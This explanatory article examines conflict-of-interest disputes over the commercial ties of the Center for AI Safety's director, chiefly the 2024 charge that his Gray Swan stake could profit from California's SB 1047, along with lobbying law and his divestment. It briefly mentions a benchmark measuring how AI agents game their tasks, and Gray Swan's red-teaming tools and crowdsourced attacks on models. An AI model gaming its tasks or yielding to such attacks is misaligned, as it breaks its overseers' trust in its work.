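# Conflict-of-interest disputes over the commercial ties of the Center for AI Safety's director

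## The Center for AI Safety, its director and the meaning of a conflict of interest

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the risks of artificial intelligence, trains people to work on them and campaigns for safety standards. Its director is the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. While running CAIS, he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing for AI models, and advised the AI companies xAI, Scale AI and Meta. In July 2024 critics objected that he could profit through Gray Swan from SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The CAIS Action Fund, a separate lobbying organisation that he also headed, was co-sponsoring the bill. He gave up his stake in Gray Swan within days. In November 2026 he stopped advising AI companies. On the same day CAIS published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced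 that CAIS had signed a public statement against Anthropic, a rival of the companies he had advised. The disputes concern whether someone with such ties can give independent advice on AI companies and the laws that govern them, and what he should do about the ties so that others can rely on his advice.

### The nonprofit and its funders

CAIS was founded in April 2022. Hendrycks started it after his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a profile in TIME; Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a page of data on the nonprofit, lists Oliver Zhang as a co-founder. In its first year it had five employees and ran a research workshop, a competition on detecting hidden flaws in AI models and a fellowship for philosophers. It became widely known in May 2023 for a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and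 nuclear war. CAIS's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

CAIS now also runs a computing cluster and online courses, and it publishes benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. CheatBench, a benchmark from September 2026, measures how much AI agents game the tasks they are given. Benchmark results can affect the reputations of competing companies even when no law is at issue. Hendrycks is not the only senior person at CAIS with a past in the industry. In June 2026, according to *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the nonprofit gave its new post of president to Kim, an early xAI employee who had previously worked at Scale AI.

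Most of the early money came through Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a recommended $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022, and a further $4,025,729 was recommended in April 2023. A last $1,866,559 followed in October 2023, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* (2023) describes as about one year of operating support. The three grants total roughly $11 million, compared with total CAIS revenue of $6.66 million in 2022. Despite the exit grant, Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists Good Ventures among the funders of 2025. This could be new money or an older payment listed under a later date, since such databases rely on tax filings, which lag.

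AI developers have also contributed small amounts. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile that draws on grantmakers' tax returns, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS for 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 of this, under 3 percent, for safety research. Although the grant was small and went to the organisation, not its director, OpenAI's products fall within the subject CAIS studies. By 2024 CAIS had revenue of $10.2 million and assets of $12.6 million, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*.

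### Why CAIS lobbies through a separate fund

CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts, as CAIS tells them in *Help us mitigate AI risks*. In return, the charity must limit its lobbying. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is a vague standard. A charity can instead elect a numerical test, which sets the lobbying limit at 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission, then a falling share, down to 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million. The limit cannot exceed $1 million a year. An organisation under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without a cap in pursuit of its social purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

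The 2024 figures show why a second organisation was useful. Impala puts the CAIS budget for that year at about $7.2 million, which would have permitted some $510,000 of lobbying under the numerical test. The CAIS Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), paid outside lobbyists $501,237, according to its tax return, which the data site Siviq republishes. That was about a fifth of the $2.39 million the Fund spent, and it excludes the time of the Fund's own staff. CAIS could have paid the lobbyists itself, but doing so would have used nearly all of its lobbying allowance.

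Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* dates the Fund's formation to July 2023. The Fund formally launched a year later in Washington, with Hendrycks on the panel. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*, a review of 2024, lists co-sponsoring SB 1047 among the year's work. The two organisations file separate returns, and the Fund reported no "related" organisation, which the form defines mainly by legal control. But they overlap in practice. Hendrycks was the principal officer of both, and the Fund gave CAIS's web address as its own. The public version of the Fund's return omits donors' names, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether anyone with money in AI companies helped pay for the campaign on SB 1047.

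### Hendrycks and his commercial roles

Hendrycks became known for technical research before he turned to policy. *Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, credits him with GELU, a mathematical function used in many leading language models, and MMLU, which became one of the standard benchmarks for testing such models' knowledge. His main job is at CAIS, which paid him $119,465 in 2022. In 2024 the post of executive director, which he holds, paid about $321,000.

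He has also held roles in industry alongside that job. TIME reported that he became xAI's safety adviser in 2023, the year Elon Musk launched the company, for $1 a year and no equity (ownership share). *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), gave the same terms in April 2025. The MATS biography also lists a role with Scale AI. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from these profiles.

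| Company | Role | Pay | Equity | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Co-founder | — | A stake, which he gave up in July 2024 | By July 2024 | — |
| xAI | Safety adviser | $1 a year | None | 2023 | November 2026 |
| Scale AI | Adviser | — | — | — | By November 2026 |
| Meta | Adviser | — | — | — | By November 2026 |

The first two rows show different kinds of interest. The value of a stake in Gray Swan would rise and fall with the company's sales. A dollar a year from xAI gives an adviser no comparable reason to want the company to prosper, though he may still come to share its leaders' outlook or want to keep his access to them.

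### Duty, interest and remedy

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money or loyalty, could sway a judgment that someone should base on a primary duty. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the idea much of its present form in a 1993 article about doctors and medical researchers. Whether someone has a conflict depends on their position, not on what they were thinking, so a person can have one and still judge well. Denying any influence, or later proving that the judgment was good, therefore does not show that there was no conflict. For the same reason, a charge of conflict of interest, even a correct one, is not an accusation of corruption.

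Suppose a parent who owns a quarter of a local bakery sits on the school committee that hires the caterer for the summer fair. Her conflict of interest is only potential while the committee has no caterer to choose, and it becomes actual when the bakery puts in a bid. If she has sold her share but her name is still over the shop door, she has an apparent conflict, because the other parents may reasonably believe that she stands to gain. That belief can damage trust in the committee's choice even though it is mistaken.

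She has three remedies. She can disclose her share to the committee, which lets the other members discount her advice, but she still profits if the bakery wins. She can recuse herself by staying out of the discussion and the vote, which works if the other members can decide without her and do not feel they owe her a favour. Or she can divest by selling the share, so that she no longer profits if the bakery wins, though she may still be friends with the baker.

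At a small advocacy organisation, recusal is the hardest of these to carry out. A committee of parents can manage without one member for an evening, but the head of an organisation that exists to influence AI policy can hardly avoid working on it. Even if he did, his staff would still know his views and interests.

### What the law requires and what the filings answer

In the United States, the duties of a nonprofit's officers come mainly from state law. Officers owe the organisation a duty of care, roughly the attention a sensible person would give in the same position, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests before their own when they act for it. Federal tax law also bars charities from diverting income to insiders. Insiders who take more than fair value from a charity or a 501(c)(4) must pay a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and then a further 200 percent if they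 fail to correct the transaction.

These federal rules were designed to address deals between insiders and their own organisations. So was Schedule L, an attachment to the annual return. Organisations must use it to report loans, grants and business transactions with officers, their relatives and the businesses they control, according to the general note in ProPublica's *Child Safety Network Inc*, a page about an unrelated charity. The charge over SB 1047 does not depend on such a deal. Gray Swan could benefit from a new law without any money moving between it and the Action Fund, and Schedule L would not record that benefit. The Fund reported no business dealings with insiders in 2024, which is compatible with the critics' allegations.

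In the governance section of its annual return, IRS Form 990, an organisation must state whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether its officers, directors and key employees must disclose each year any interests that could cause conflicts, and whether it regularly monitors and enforces the policy. The tax code does not require such a policy, as the form states at the head of the section, so answering "no" would be lawful, though embarrassing.

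The IRS instructions to the form define a conflict of interest as arising when someone in authority could benefit financially from a decision made in that role, including indirectly through a business with which the person is closely associated. A founder's stake in a testing company fits this definition if a bill he decides to support would bring the company customers. The instructions exclude divided duties to two organisations when the person has no material financial interest. An adviser to xAI who is paid $1 a year and holds no equity therefore falls largely outside the IRS definition but within the wider one, which covers loyalty as well as money. Much of the later disagreement about Hendrycks's unpaid posts depends on which definition a person uses.

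On its return for 2024, the year of SB 1047, the Action Fund answered yes to all three questions. It explained that directors, officers and key employees agree to the policy when they join and disclose any conflicts, "which are then handled in accordance with the policy." The form does not require details of particular cases, so these answers do not show whether Hendrycks disclosed his stake in Gray Swan to the Fund, or whether anyone discussed recusal. They also cover only the Fund, because CAIS is a separate organisation that files its own return.

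The Fund's board had two voting members, one of them independent, and was too small to provide much of a check. The return names three people: Hendrycks, the unpaid president, who worked five hours a week; Varun Krovi, the executive director, who received $293,975 in pay and benefits; and Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel, who received $132,280. Since the form does not count a salaried employee as independent, the independent member appears to have been Hendrycks. The form's definition of independence covers only a director's pay from and dealings with the organisation, not interests elsewhere. If so, a recusal by Hendrycks would have left the decision to one director, who was an employee of the organisation Hendrycks was president of.

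### The board of CAIS and its investments

CAIS began with a board of three. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which reproduces data from the 2022 return, lists Hendrycks as president, Zhang as treasurer and Rune Kvist as a director, the last two unpaid. By December 2023 the board included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds organisations working on catastrophic risk. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) mentions both his board seat and his angel investing, which means putting his own money into young companies.

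Some of that money went into AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Moskovitz, whose foundation later became the largest early funder of CAIS, took part in the same round. Tallinn also backed DeepMind. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. An investor can sincerely hold that motive and still gain when the company does well, so the motive does not remove the conflict.

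These investments do not show what Tallinn owns today, and neither would Form 990, because directors do not have to list their private shareholdings there. The same goes for Zhang and Kvist. If Tallinn kept his Anthropic shares and his seat, his financial interest in November 2026 conflicted with the statement CAIS signed. The director's advisory ties, by contrast, were to Anthropic's competitors.

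## The 2024 charge that Gray Swan could profit from SB 1047

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University on how AI models fail under deliberate attack. Its founders include Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive; Zico Kolter, the chief scientist, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024; and Hendrycks, whose title was chief strategy advisor. The company launched publicly in July 2024, while the California Assembly was considering SB 1047. The next day, Hendrycks was responding to people on X who suggested that he stood to profit from the bill.

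### Ten days in July 2024

Hendrycks had been campaigning for the bill for months. Soon after its introduction in February, he posted a detailed defence of its provisions and linked to a page, paid for by the CAIS Action Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Gray Swan was then working without publicity, so legislators at the hearing had no launch announcement to connect him with a testing company. Pirate Wires, the online publication that later made the charge widely known, did not report whether he told the committee about his stake.

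On 16 July Gray Swan launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet. On 17 July Hendrycks wrote on X that the audits in the bill were different in kind from the company's work. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published by Pirate Wires on 19 July, Brandon Gorrell (2024) argued that Hendrycks could gain financially from a market the bill would create, and could also gain power over the AI industry. On 25 July Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake.

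One copy of Gorrell's article is dated 19 June 2024, and another, from Pirate Wires (2024), is dated 19 July. The July date must be right, because Gorrell mentions the testimony of 2 July. It also lets us date the launch and the first reply, which Gorrell places on "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

Shade was a tool for automated red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find how it can be made to misbehave. It ran simulated attacks on a customer's model, such as prompts meant to trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and recorded which ones worked. Cygnet was a language model that Gray Swan had trained to resist such attacks. Gorrell thought both products could do well under SB 1047, but his argument relied mainly on Shade, because the bill would have required developers to test their models.

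Pirate Wires later corrected the article twice. One correction concerned the origins of the Action Fund. The other concerned Gorrell's claim that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could designate the auditors. That was roughly true until 3 July, when an amendment removed the Division's power to accredit them, so he may have worked from an earlier version of the bill. This correction weakens the charge a little, because a company with ties to the bill's sponsor might have hoped for an advantage over its rivals if a state office could choose the auditors. The July text let any auditor who followed accepted practice do the work.

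### The Action Fund's part in drafting the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which in California made him the bill's author. The Action Fund sponsored it with the progressive group Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it. Gorrell wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". On a podcast in May, Nathan Calvin of the Fund had described a smaller role, saying that the Fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions on what went in.

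Calvin also told Pirate Wires that CAIS had set up the Fund after Wiener asked about co-sponsorship. The corrected article gives a slightly different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS created the Fund, and Wiener then asked the Fund to co-sponsor. Wiener made the first approach in both versions, which counts against the idea that Hendrycks sought a legislator who would create customers for his company.

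It does not settle how much the Fund shaped the text after Wiener asked for help. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes many of the bill's specifics to its three sponsors. He favoured the bill and drew on anonymous sources from the campaign for it. He names one contribution in particular, a public computing cluster for researchers, which came from Economic Security.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, lists compulsory third-party audits from 2028 among the committee's proposed amendments. Sponsors can suggest amendments to a committee, so the Action Fund may have influenced this one. Still, the requirement most useful to Gorrell's argument entered the bill four months after its introduction, through a committee that the Fund did not control.

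### What the bill required

When Gray Swan launched, the current version of the bill was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July. It would apply to developers of "covered models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would also be covered if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to the Assembly committee, the main threshold was about ten times the computing power behind any model of the time, so in July 2024 no company had built a model that the bill would cover. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could change the computing thresholds, but the $100 million floor would change only with inflation.

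Before training a covered model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify tests, in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and the results that would give reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause such harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It also had to review its safeguards and procedures every year. The bill allowed developers to run all these tests themselves.

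The audit was the only task that developers had to give to an outsider. From 1 January 2028, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any violations, and its internal controls, meaning the people and procedures responsible for compliance. For a first violation of the bill, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model at the cost threshold.

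The rules on auditors changed twice during the summer.

| Version | Start of audits | Who could audit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Auditors with accreditation from the Frontier Model Division |
| 3 July 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Any third-party auditor following best practices |
| Final text, August 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Any third-party auditor, under binding state rules due by 1 January 2027 |

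According to Tech Policy Press, the bill reached the Assembly floor in August with amendments that followed discussions with industry. The amendments removed a planned state regulator and replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. The California Legislature's final text also barred members of a new Board of Frontier Models, which was to approve the state's audit rules, from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The earlier start date for audits would have brought the market forward by two years, but before the legislature adopted that date, Hendrycks had announced that he was giving up his stake.

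### From the bill to a founder's shares

Hendrycks could profit from the bill, as Gorrell charged, only if it became law, developers needed safety tests to comply with it, they bought tests from outside companies, Gray Swan won some of the business, and his shares rose in value. For a conflict of interest, it was enough that this outcome looked plausible in July 2024, when he was deciding what to advise legislators and how hard to campaign.

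At that point the bill had a good chance of passing. The Senate had approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and Pirate Wires expected it to get through the Assembly easily, with a veto as the main uncertainty. Newsom did veto the bill, so nobody profited from the law, but Hendrycks could not have known in July that this would happen.

The bill would have required testing, but it is less clear how much of it would have been new. The Assembly committee argued that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If those claims were true, the law would mostly have made existing work compulsory, though any developer doing less than it claimed would have had to spend more.

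The most doubtful step in the charge is that developers would have bought tests from outside. A company that can spend $100 million training one model can employ people to attack it, and the bill allowed the company to rely on them. But the yearly certification had to name any third parties the developer relied on to validate compliance, which shows that the drafters expected some outside help. A developer facing a penalty of millions of dollars might also have wanted evidence from someone other than its own staff.

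The bill did not direct that business to Gray Swan, which had only just launched. Gorrell thought its co-founder gave it an advantage, since a customer trying to comply with a law might like to hire a company whose founder had helped shape it. He also argued that the company was already close to regulators because it had a contract worth about £129,000 with the UK government, for work on safeguards and on measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A contract of that size is weak evidence of political influence, though it does show that Gray Swan could sell this kind of expertise by the week it launched.

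The bill's text offers less support for Gorrell's suggestion that Gray Swan could set the standards that decide which models count as safe. The July version would have required developers to consider guidance from the Frontier Model Division, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, and other reputable standard-setting bodies. A popular testing tool can become an informal standard, but Gray Swan would have had to win customers for that to happen.

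If Gray Swan had won audit work under SB 1047, Hendrycks's shares would have gained value whatever his own role in the work. In one reply on X, he wrote that, as an adviser, he was not involved in any effort at Gray Swan or elsewhere to offer audits relevant to the bill. That would answer a complaint about how he spent his time, but it does not address his shares.

### The accounting-firm argument

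Hendrycks's main reply was that the audits resembled the work of the accounting firm PwC. Auditors of that type check whether a company did what it said it would do. Judging whether the company's tests were good enough is a technical evaluator's job and takes the kind of expertise that Gray Swan had. Hendrycks added that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer the audits in the bill.

Much of the bill's wording fits his description. It required developers to state their protocols' requirements objectively, so that a third party could readily tell whether they had followed them. The audit report also had to cover internal controls, a standard subject of financial audits. But the auditor had to check compliance with everything in that section of the bill, which included reasonable safeguards and tests sufficient to give reasonable assurance. It is hard to see how an auditor could report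 on those requirements without some view of whether the testing was good enough. An accounting firm would probably have needed to hire specialists for that part.

Gorrell replied that even if the auditors were accounting firms, they would need data that a tool like Shade would first have to collect. Gray Swan could therefore profit without auditing anyone, just as sellers of bookkeeping software may gain customers when a law requires companies to publish audited accounts.

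This is a good answer to Hendrycks's denial, which covered only audits. It does not show that developers would have needed to buy anything from Gray Swan, because they could have collected the data with their own tools. Gorrell's two smaller objections were that a statement about present plans leaves room for later ones, and that Hendrycks had called himself an adviser while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". The difference in titles matters for disclosure, because someone who read only that post would not have learned that Hendrycks had co-founded the company or that he owned part of it.

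Gray Swan (2024) went further than Hendrycks had. It said on 25 July that it had no position on SB 1047, that its business model did not depend on the bill, and that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company. It also promised not to design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. These public commitments address Gorrell's worry about later plans, but not his point about data, since a developer can use a testing tool to comply with a law even if nobody designed the tool for that purpose.

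### How much money was at stake

Neither Gorrell nor Gray Swan put a figure on the possible gain. A rough estimate can be made for 2028, the first year of compulsory audits under the July text. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations will exist by the end of that year, with 90 percent confidence. The bill imposed its duties on developers, many of which would have several such models, so the estimate first has to turn models into developers. It uses these assumptions, which are round numbers chosen for illustration:

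- Each developer has five covered models.
- Each developer spends $1 million a year on outside testing, about the price of six contracts like the one with the UK government.
- Half of that spending would not have happened without the law.
- Gray Swan wins a fifth of the extra business.
- Investors value the company at ten times its yearly sales.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 45 | 148 |
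| Covered developers | 9 | 30 |
| Outside testing per year | $9 million | $30 million |
| Part due to the law | $4.5 million | $15 million |
| Extra yearly sales for Gray Swan | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Extra value of the company | $9 million | $30 million |
| Gain on each 10 percent of the shares | $0.9 million | $3 million |

The estimated gain varies directly with the assumptions. It would be close to zero if developers did all their own testing, and ten times the estimate if each spent $10 million on outside tests. The forecast leaves out the bill's cost floor, which would exclude cheaper models, and this omission raises the estimate. But the forecast's median is probably too low because its data have gaps. The estimate excludes audit fees because Gray Swan said it would not sell audits.

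A market of this size would be small compared with the cost of training the models, but it could still make one person a lot of money. On these assumptions, the gain on a 10% stake in the company would have been three to nine times what CAIS paid its executive director in 2024. This possible gain was several years off and depended on a bill that might fail, but it was large enough for a reasonable outsider to care about.

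### Who repeated the charge

In November, after the bill had failed, Fortune (2024) reported that unnamed critics had accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because SB 1047 would require companies to use auditing tools. This description was loose, since the bill required companies to hire auditors and did not prescribe any tools. The article also names the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as opponents of the bill, but that is not evidence that either of them raised the issue of Gray Swan.

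Several of the bill's opponents had money at stake. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned loudly against it, had backed a billion-dollar AI startup founded by Li. Ron Conway, an investor with some AI holdings and a major donor to Newsom, apparently lobbied against the bill too, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which were among the companies most likely to bear the cost of complying, also opposed it. But Anthropic supported the bill after changes to the text, as did xAI, which Hendrycks advised.

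Few people expect impartial advice from an investor who campaigns openly against a costly law, so Li is a closer comparison to Hendrycks. She wrote an op-ed against the bill in Fortune, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited her as a leading academic authority. Neither the op-ed nor Pelosi's statement mentioned Li's startup, according to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Any argument that readers needed to know about Hendrycks's shares to judge his support for the bill also applies to Li's company and her opposition.

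Hendrycks owned part of a testing company while he campaigned for a law that required testing. Alexander describes the people who raised the charge against him as trolls trying to discredit his lobbying. Some of them may have had that motive, but their motives don't affect whether he had a conflict of interest.

### Gray Swan's business since 2024

Gray Swan has grown without SB 1047. In May 2026, Sam Link announced in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (2026) that the company had raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. The company had more than 20 customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta used its platform, and 11 recent system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's safety, cited its evaluations.

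Shade is still one of Gray Swan's main products, and now runs attacks automatically before a model is released and as customers update their software. Cygnal, whose name is easily confused with the earlier Cygnet's, monitors models in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. The company also runs Arena, an ongoing competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. It uses the successful attacks to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal.

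These sales support the company's claim in 2024 that its business did not depend on the bill, but they also make Gorrell's chain look more realistic than it did at the time. Leading developers buy safety testing from outside, and some buy it from Gray Swan, including two that had opposed SB 1047. A law requiring tests might have increased those sales, although voluntary purchases cannot show by how much. Link's announcement lists tighter regulation around the world among the reasons insecure AI is becoming more costly. Gray Swan now uses regulation as part of its case to customers and investors, even though it took no side on SB 1047.

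Outside audits have returned in a voluntary form. In December 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on a meeting between the Trump administration and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the underlying accord as nonbinding. The White House said the auditors would "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That sounds closer to technical evaluation than to the accounting-style check Hendrycks described in 2024.

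Three of the six companies are already Gray Swan customers, but the products in Link's announcement do not include audits, which is consistent with Gray Swan's 2024 promise. If Gray Swan did start doing audits, it would break that promise and have its own conflict of interest, because it would be judging companies that pay it for testing. It could still benefit without breaking the promise, in the way Gorrell described, by supplying test results for other firms to audit. Hendrycks would not profit through the stake he held in 2024, because he gave it up 22 months before the $40 million round.

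## The divestment of July 2024 and what it left in place

On 25 July 2024, nine days after its launch and six days after Gorrell's article, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his shares. In the same statement, it promised never to become a compliance auditor. It also argued that the company and SB 1047 dealt with very different aspects of AI safety, and that its products were for developers of every size. But the few companies the bill covered were also the ones with the most money to spend on testing. Employees could give their own views on the bill but not speak for the company.

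The company wrote that Hendrycks "has decided to divest his entire financial stake" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. It said he was doing so "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company acknowledged only the appearance of a conflict, but Hendrycks had an actual one, because his shares gave him a financial interest in a law he was urging legislators to pass.

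Gray Swan also called Hendrycks "one of our advisors", much as he had described himself on X the week before.

Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that Hendrycks also announced this himself, responding to his critics with a post on X that said he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser. Gray Swan did not mention the critics and said it was speaking up because of his association with the bill. That association was already months old, while the public criticism had begun only the week before, so Goldman's account explains the timing better.

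The divestment went further in one respect than the company's promises, which covered only SB 1047. Gorrell had also suggested that Gray Swan's contract with the UK government put it in a good position to sponsor similar legislation there and sell into the resulting market. The statement left the company free to do this, but without shares, Hendrycks would not profit directly from such a law anywhere.

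### What is known about the stake

Neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan has published the size of the stake, and it is unclear how he acquired it. Goldman described him as an investor, which suggests that he paid for his shares, while Pirate Wires called him a co-founder, and founders often receive shares for little or no money. If he received them as a founder, divesting mostly cost him the money they might have brought later, but if he bought them with savings, he may have lost those too.

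The only figure in circulation for the value of Hendrycks's Gray Swan stake is wrong. After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity when "trolls" tried to turn it into a conflict of interest. Because the criticism had been about Gray Swan, the figure reads as the value of that stake. After readers questioned it, Alexander added a footnote explaining that the Gray Swan equity "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million referred to xAI shares that Hendrycks says he turned down.

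So the figure relates to a different company and an offer he declined, and it is based on his own account. Alexander left the original sentence unchanged and put the correction at the end of a long post, where many readers will miss it.

A rough calculation also suggests that the stake was worth much less than $20 million. For it to be worth that much, the whole company would have to be worth $200 million if Hendrycks owned 10 percent, or $60 million if he owned a third. Gray Swan had only just launched, and the one contract Gorrell reported was small. Investors do sometimes pay such prices for companies with hardly any sales, so this is not proof. The footnote also sets no lower limit, so it is consistent with a stake worth several million dollars or a few thousand.

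There is no public account of what happened to the shares, and the possibilities have different consequences:

- If he sold them, he was paid, and the price may have included whatever the buyer expected SB 1047 to add to Gray Swan's sales. He would then have collected part of the disputed gain in advance.
- If he donated them to a charity, he gave up the proceeds but may have received a tax deduction. A gift to CAIS would have moved the financial interest to the nonprofit he directs.
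- If he surrendered them to the company, the remaining shareholders each came to own a larger part of it. They would probably have included the co-founders he went on advising.

Alexander's phrase "gave away" is weak evidence of a donation or a surrender, because it comes from a sentence he later corrected.

No public record confirms that the divestment was completed. Both announcements said Hendrycks was going to divest, but neither said when. American private companies do not have to publish their shareholders' names, so outsiders cannot check. Two later statements suggest that he did divest. Alexander's footnote refers to the divestment in the past tense. And when Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, he told Goldman, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." If he was still advising Gray Swan at the time, that remark means he had no equity there either.

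Nothing public suggests that Hendrycks kept the shares, and his co-founders, who had announced the divestment in the company's name, would probably have known if he had. But the evidence that he gave them up consists of statements by him and people friendly to him. He or Gray Swan could have settled the matter in one sentence by saying when the shares were transferred and to whom.

### The ties that remained

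The announced terms ended his financial interest but left his other connections to the company in place.

| Connection to Gray Swan | Before the announcement | Under the announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | A stake of undisclosed size | None |
| Pay | Not public | None |
| Position | Co-founder and chief strategy advisor | Unpaid adviser |
| Working relationship with the other founders | Yes | Yes |
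| Professional interest in its methods | Yes | Yes |

The divestment addresses the financial part of Gorrell's charge, but not his worry that the company's tools could set the standard for safe models. An unpaid adviser can still influence those tools, and Gray Swan said it looked forward to the director's continued contributions to its "products and services".

He also had ordinary reasons to want the company to do well, since he had helped start it and its success would benefit people he had worked with and reflect well on him. Such motives are harder to measure than shares, and divesting could not remove them. He could have given up his advisory role, the most visible remaining tie, but he and Gray Swan chose to keep it.

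His professional interest in the company's methods is less troubling, though it matters when weighing his advice. In a New York Times interview carried by the NZ Herald, Hendrycks argued that the bill would push the largest technology companies to identify and remove harmful behaviour from their most expensive systems. Gray Swan's red-teaming tool, Shade, was built to identify such behaviour. Someone who believes that testing can find dangerous flaws has a good reason both to support a law that requires tests and to found a company that sells them.

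A belief of this kind does not show that money influenced him. Most experts have built their careers on some method, and a legislature that refused to hear from them would learn very little. But an expert whose career is built on testing may overrate it compared with other ways of making AI safer, so legislators would do well to ask someone else how the approaches compare.

Neither Hendrycks nor the company promised that he would never hold shares in it again, so a suspicious observer could imagine that he would be rewarded once the bill had passed. There is no evidence of such an arrangement, but a public promise to hold no equity for a fixed period would have made the suspicion harder to sustain.

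### How late the divestment came

By 25 July Hendrycks had already done much of the work that the divestment was meant to protect. According to Gorrell, Gray Swan was developing its tools while he was involved with the bill. These accounts do not make clear when the company was founded, so the length of the overlap is uncertain, but it included at least his testimony in the Assembly.

On 15 July, the day before Gray Swan's launch, Fortune (2024) reported that lobbying over the bill had reached a crescendo in recent weeks. Wiener told the magazine that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Anyone planning to hide a financial interest in the bill would have had good reason to delay the launch until after the final vote, so the timing looks more like carelessness about how the two projects would appear together.

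The divestment did come before the last and most important decisions. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, reported the Assembly's 49 to 15 approval nearly five weeks after Gray Swan's statement. The Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill had been introduced nearly eight months before the veto, and the divestment announcement came roughly two months before it.

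The divestment could not change advice that Hendrycks or the Fund had already given. But the bill remained open to amendment for another month, so Wiener's staff could have reviewed the sections on testing and audits again with Hendrycks's stake in mind.

### What he could have done earlier

Hendrycks could easily have disclosed his interest in Gray Swan. At the hearing on 2 July, he could have told the committee that he had co-founded a company that would soon sell safety tests for AI models. He could have done this without naming the company, so its wish for secrecy was not a serious obstacle. He could also have told Wiener's office when he co-founded the company or when the Fund began advising on the bill, whichever came later, and added a line about it to his public posts.

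Hendrycks may have told Wiener or the Fund about his stake in private. That would have helped the people drafting the bill, but not the legislators and members of the public who heard him argue for it. Even if he had disclosed the stake publicly, they would have had to judge how far to discount what he said, and experiments in other fields suggest people do this badly.

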